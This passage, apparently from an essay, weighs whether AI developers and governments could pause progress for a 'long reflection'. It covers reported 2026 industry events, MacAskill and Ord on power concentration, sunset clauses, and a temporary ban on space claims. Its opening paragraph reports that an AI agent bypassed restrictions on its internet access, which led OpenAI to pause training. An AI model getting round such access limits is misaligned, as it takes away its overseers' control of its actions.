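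Events in 2026 give some evidence about whether AI developers can wait even briefly. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and the Associated Press reported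 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Trump and six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. These events show that a company can stop for a while after a problem with its own systems, but they don't show that rivals can hold one another back for a year, let alone for centuries.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that many people who worry about existential risk favour quite intense concentration of power, because reducing the number of rivals is one way to stop a race. He disagrees, because any single ruler would probably hold the wrong moral view even after reflection. The people who win supreme power have often been cruel, and they no longer have equals to tell them when they are wrong. His argument also applies to a committee in charge of a reflection. Its members would have power for as long as the reflection lasted, which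 would give them a reason never to declare it finished.

Larks fears that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Japan's rulers tightly restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, yet they kept the peace and the arts flourished, so the case doesn't show that people in a closed society stop thinking. But it took American warships, arriving in 1853, to end the policy, and if the whole world paused, nobody outside could force a change.

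The reflection might also end without agreement. MacAskill doubts that most people would take part seriously, since few now spend much time or money examining their ethics, and some believers might use technology to shut out arguments against their faith. Ord's fallback is a trade that divides the galaxies among people with different ideals, but each group's share would depend on how much power it had by then. The rules people adopted for safety centuries earlier would have done much to determine how that power was distributed.

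### Keeping the options open

MacAskill lists four ways to keep options open: preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, governing space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would speed up its own improvement.

A reauthorisation clause can make a commitment temporary by setting a date on which the law expires unless the legislature votes to renew it. Those who want to keep the law then have to win the argument again. The Patriot Act shows how this can fail. Congress set several of the act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but made most of them permanent the following year. It repeatedly extended the rest, and the last of them lapsed in 2020. The clause forced Congress to debate the powers and eventually ended some of them, but it couldn't stop a frightened legislature from removing the expiry date.

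A temporary ban on claiming resources in space would address a different danger, that whoever gets there first will keep everything. Two treaties are partial precedents. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, although a 2015 US law lets American companies own what they mine there. The Antarctic Treaty has frozen territorial claims since 1961, but Antarctica has offered little that anyone could profitably take.

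If the ban ended after 500 years, the delay would lose only one part in ten million of what humanity could achieve, based on Ord's estimate. It is harder to decide what should happen if people can't agree on a replacement. If the ban expires unless they renew it every twenty years, and each vote has a 95% chance of renewing it, it has only a 28% chance of lasting the 500 years. One failed vote could start a rush of claims that nobody can reverse. If the ban instead continues until a large majority replaces it, anyone who wants space left untouched forever only has to prevent that majority from forming. Neither rule is neutral, so Cremer and Kemp's objection applies even to a measure meant to postpone the choice. Still, people who disagree about the best use of a galaxy might find it easier to agree on a voting rule.

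### What would show that the order works

People could test parts of the plan well before a long reflection began. Researchers could give people with opposed ideals a list of safety measures and let each person veto any they couldn't accept. If the measures nobody vetoed could reduce the risk to something like 1% per century, humanity could begin the first stage without a shared ideal. If those measures barely reduced the risk, Cremer and Kemp would be right that safety depends on choosing between values first.

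Governments would also have to show that they can give up emergency powers when an emergency ends and keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. A treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems would be a much better test than the Antarctic Treaty, especially if it lasted through several changes of government in rival countries.

Reflection is harder to test. Researchers could put the same moral question to many randomly chosen assemblies, keep them apart for a year or two, and see whether their answers moved closer together. If each assembly just became more committed to the view that most of its members started with, longer reflection would look much less promising. If the assemblies converged, they might still share a mistake, and researchers could learn little from a two-year trial about five centuries of reflection. Anyone who began a long reflection would therefore need a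 way to end it that didn't depend on the consent of the people running it.
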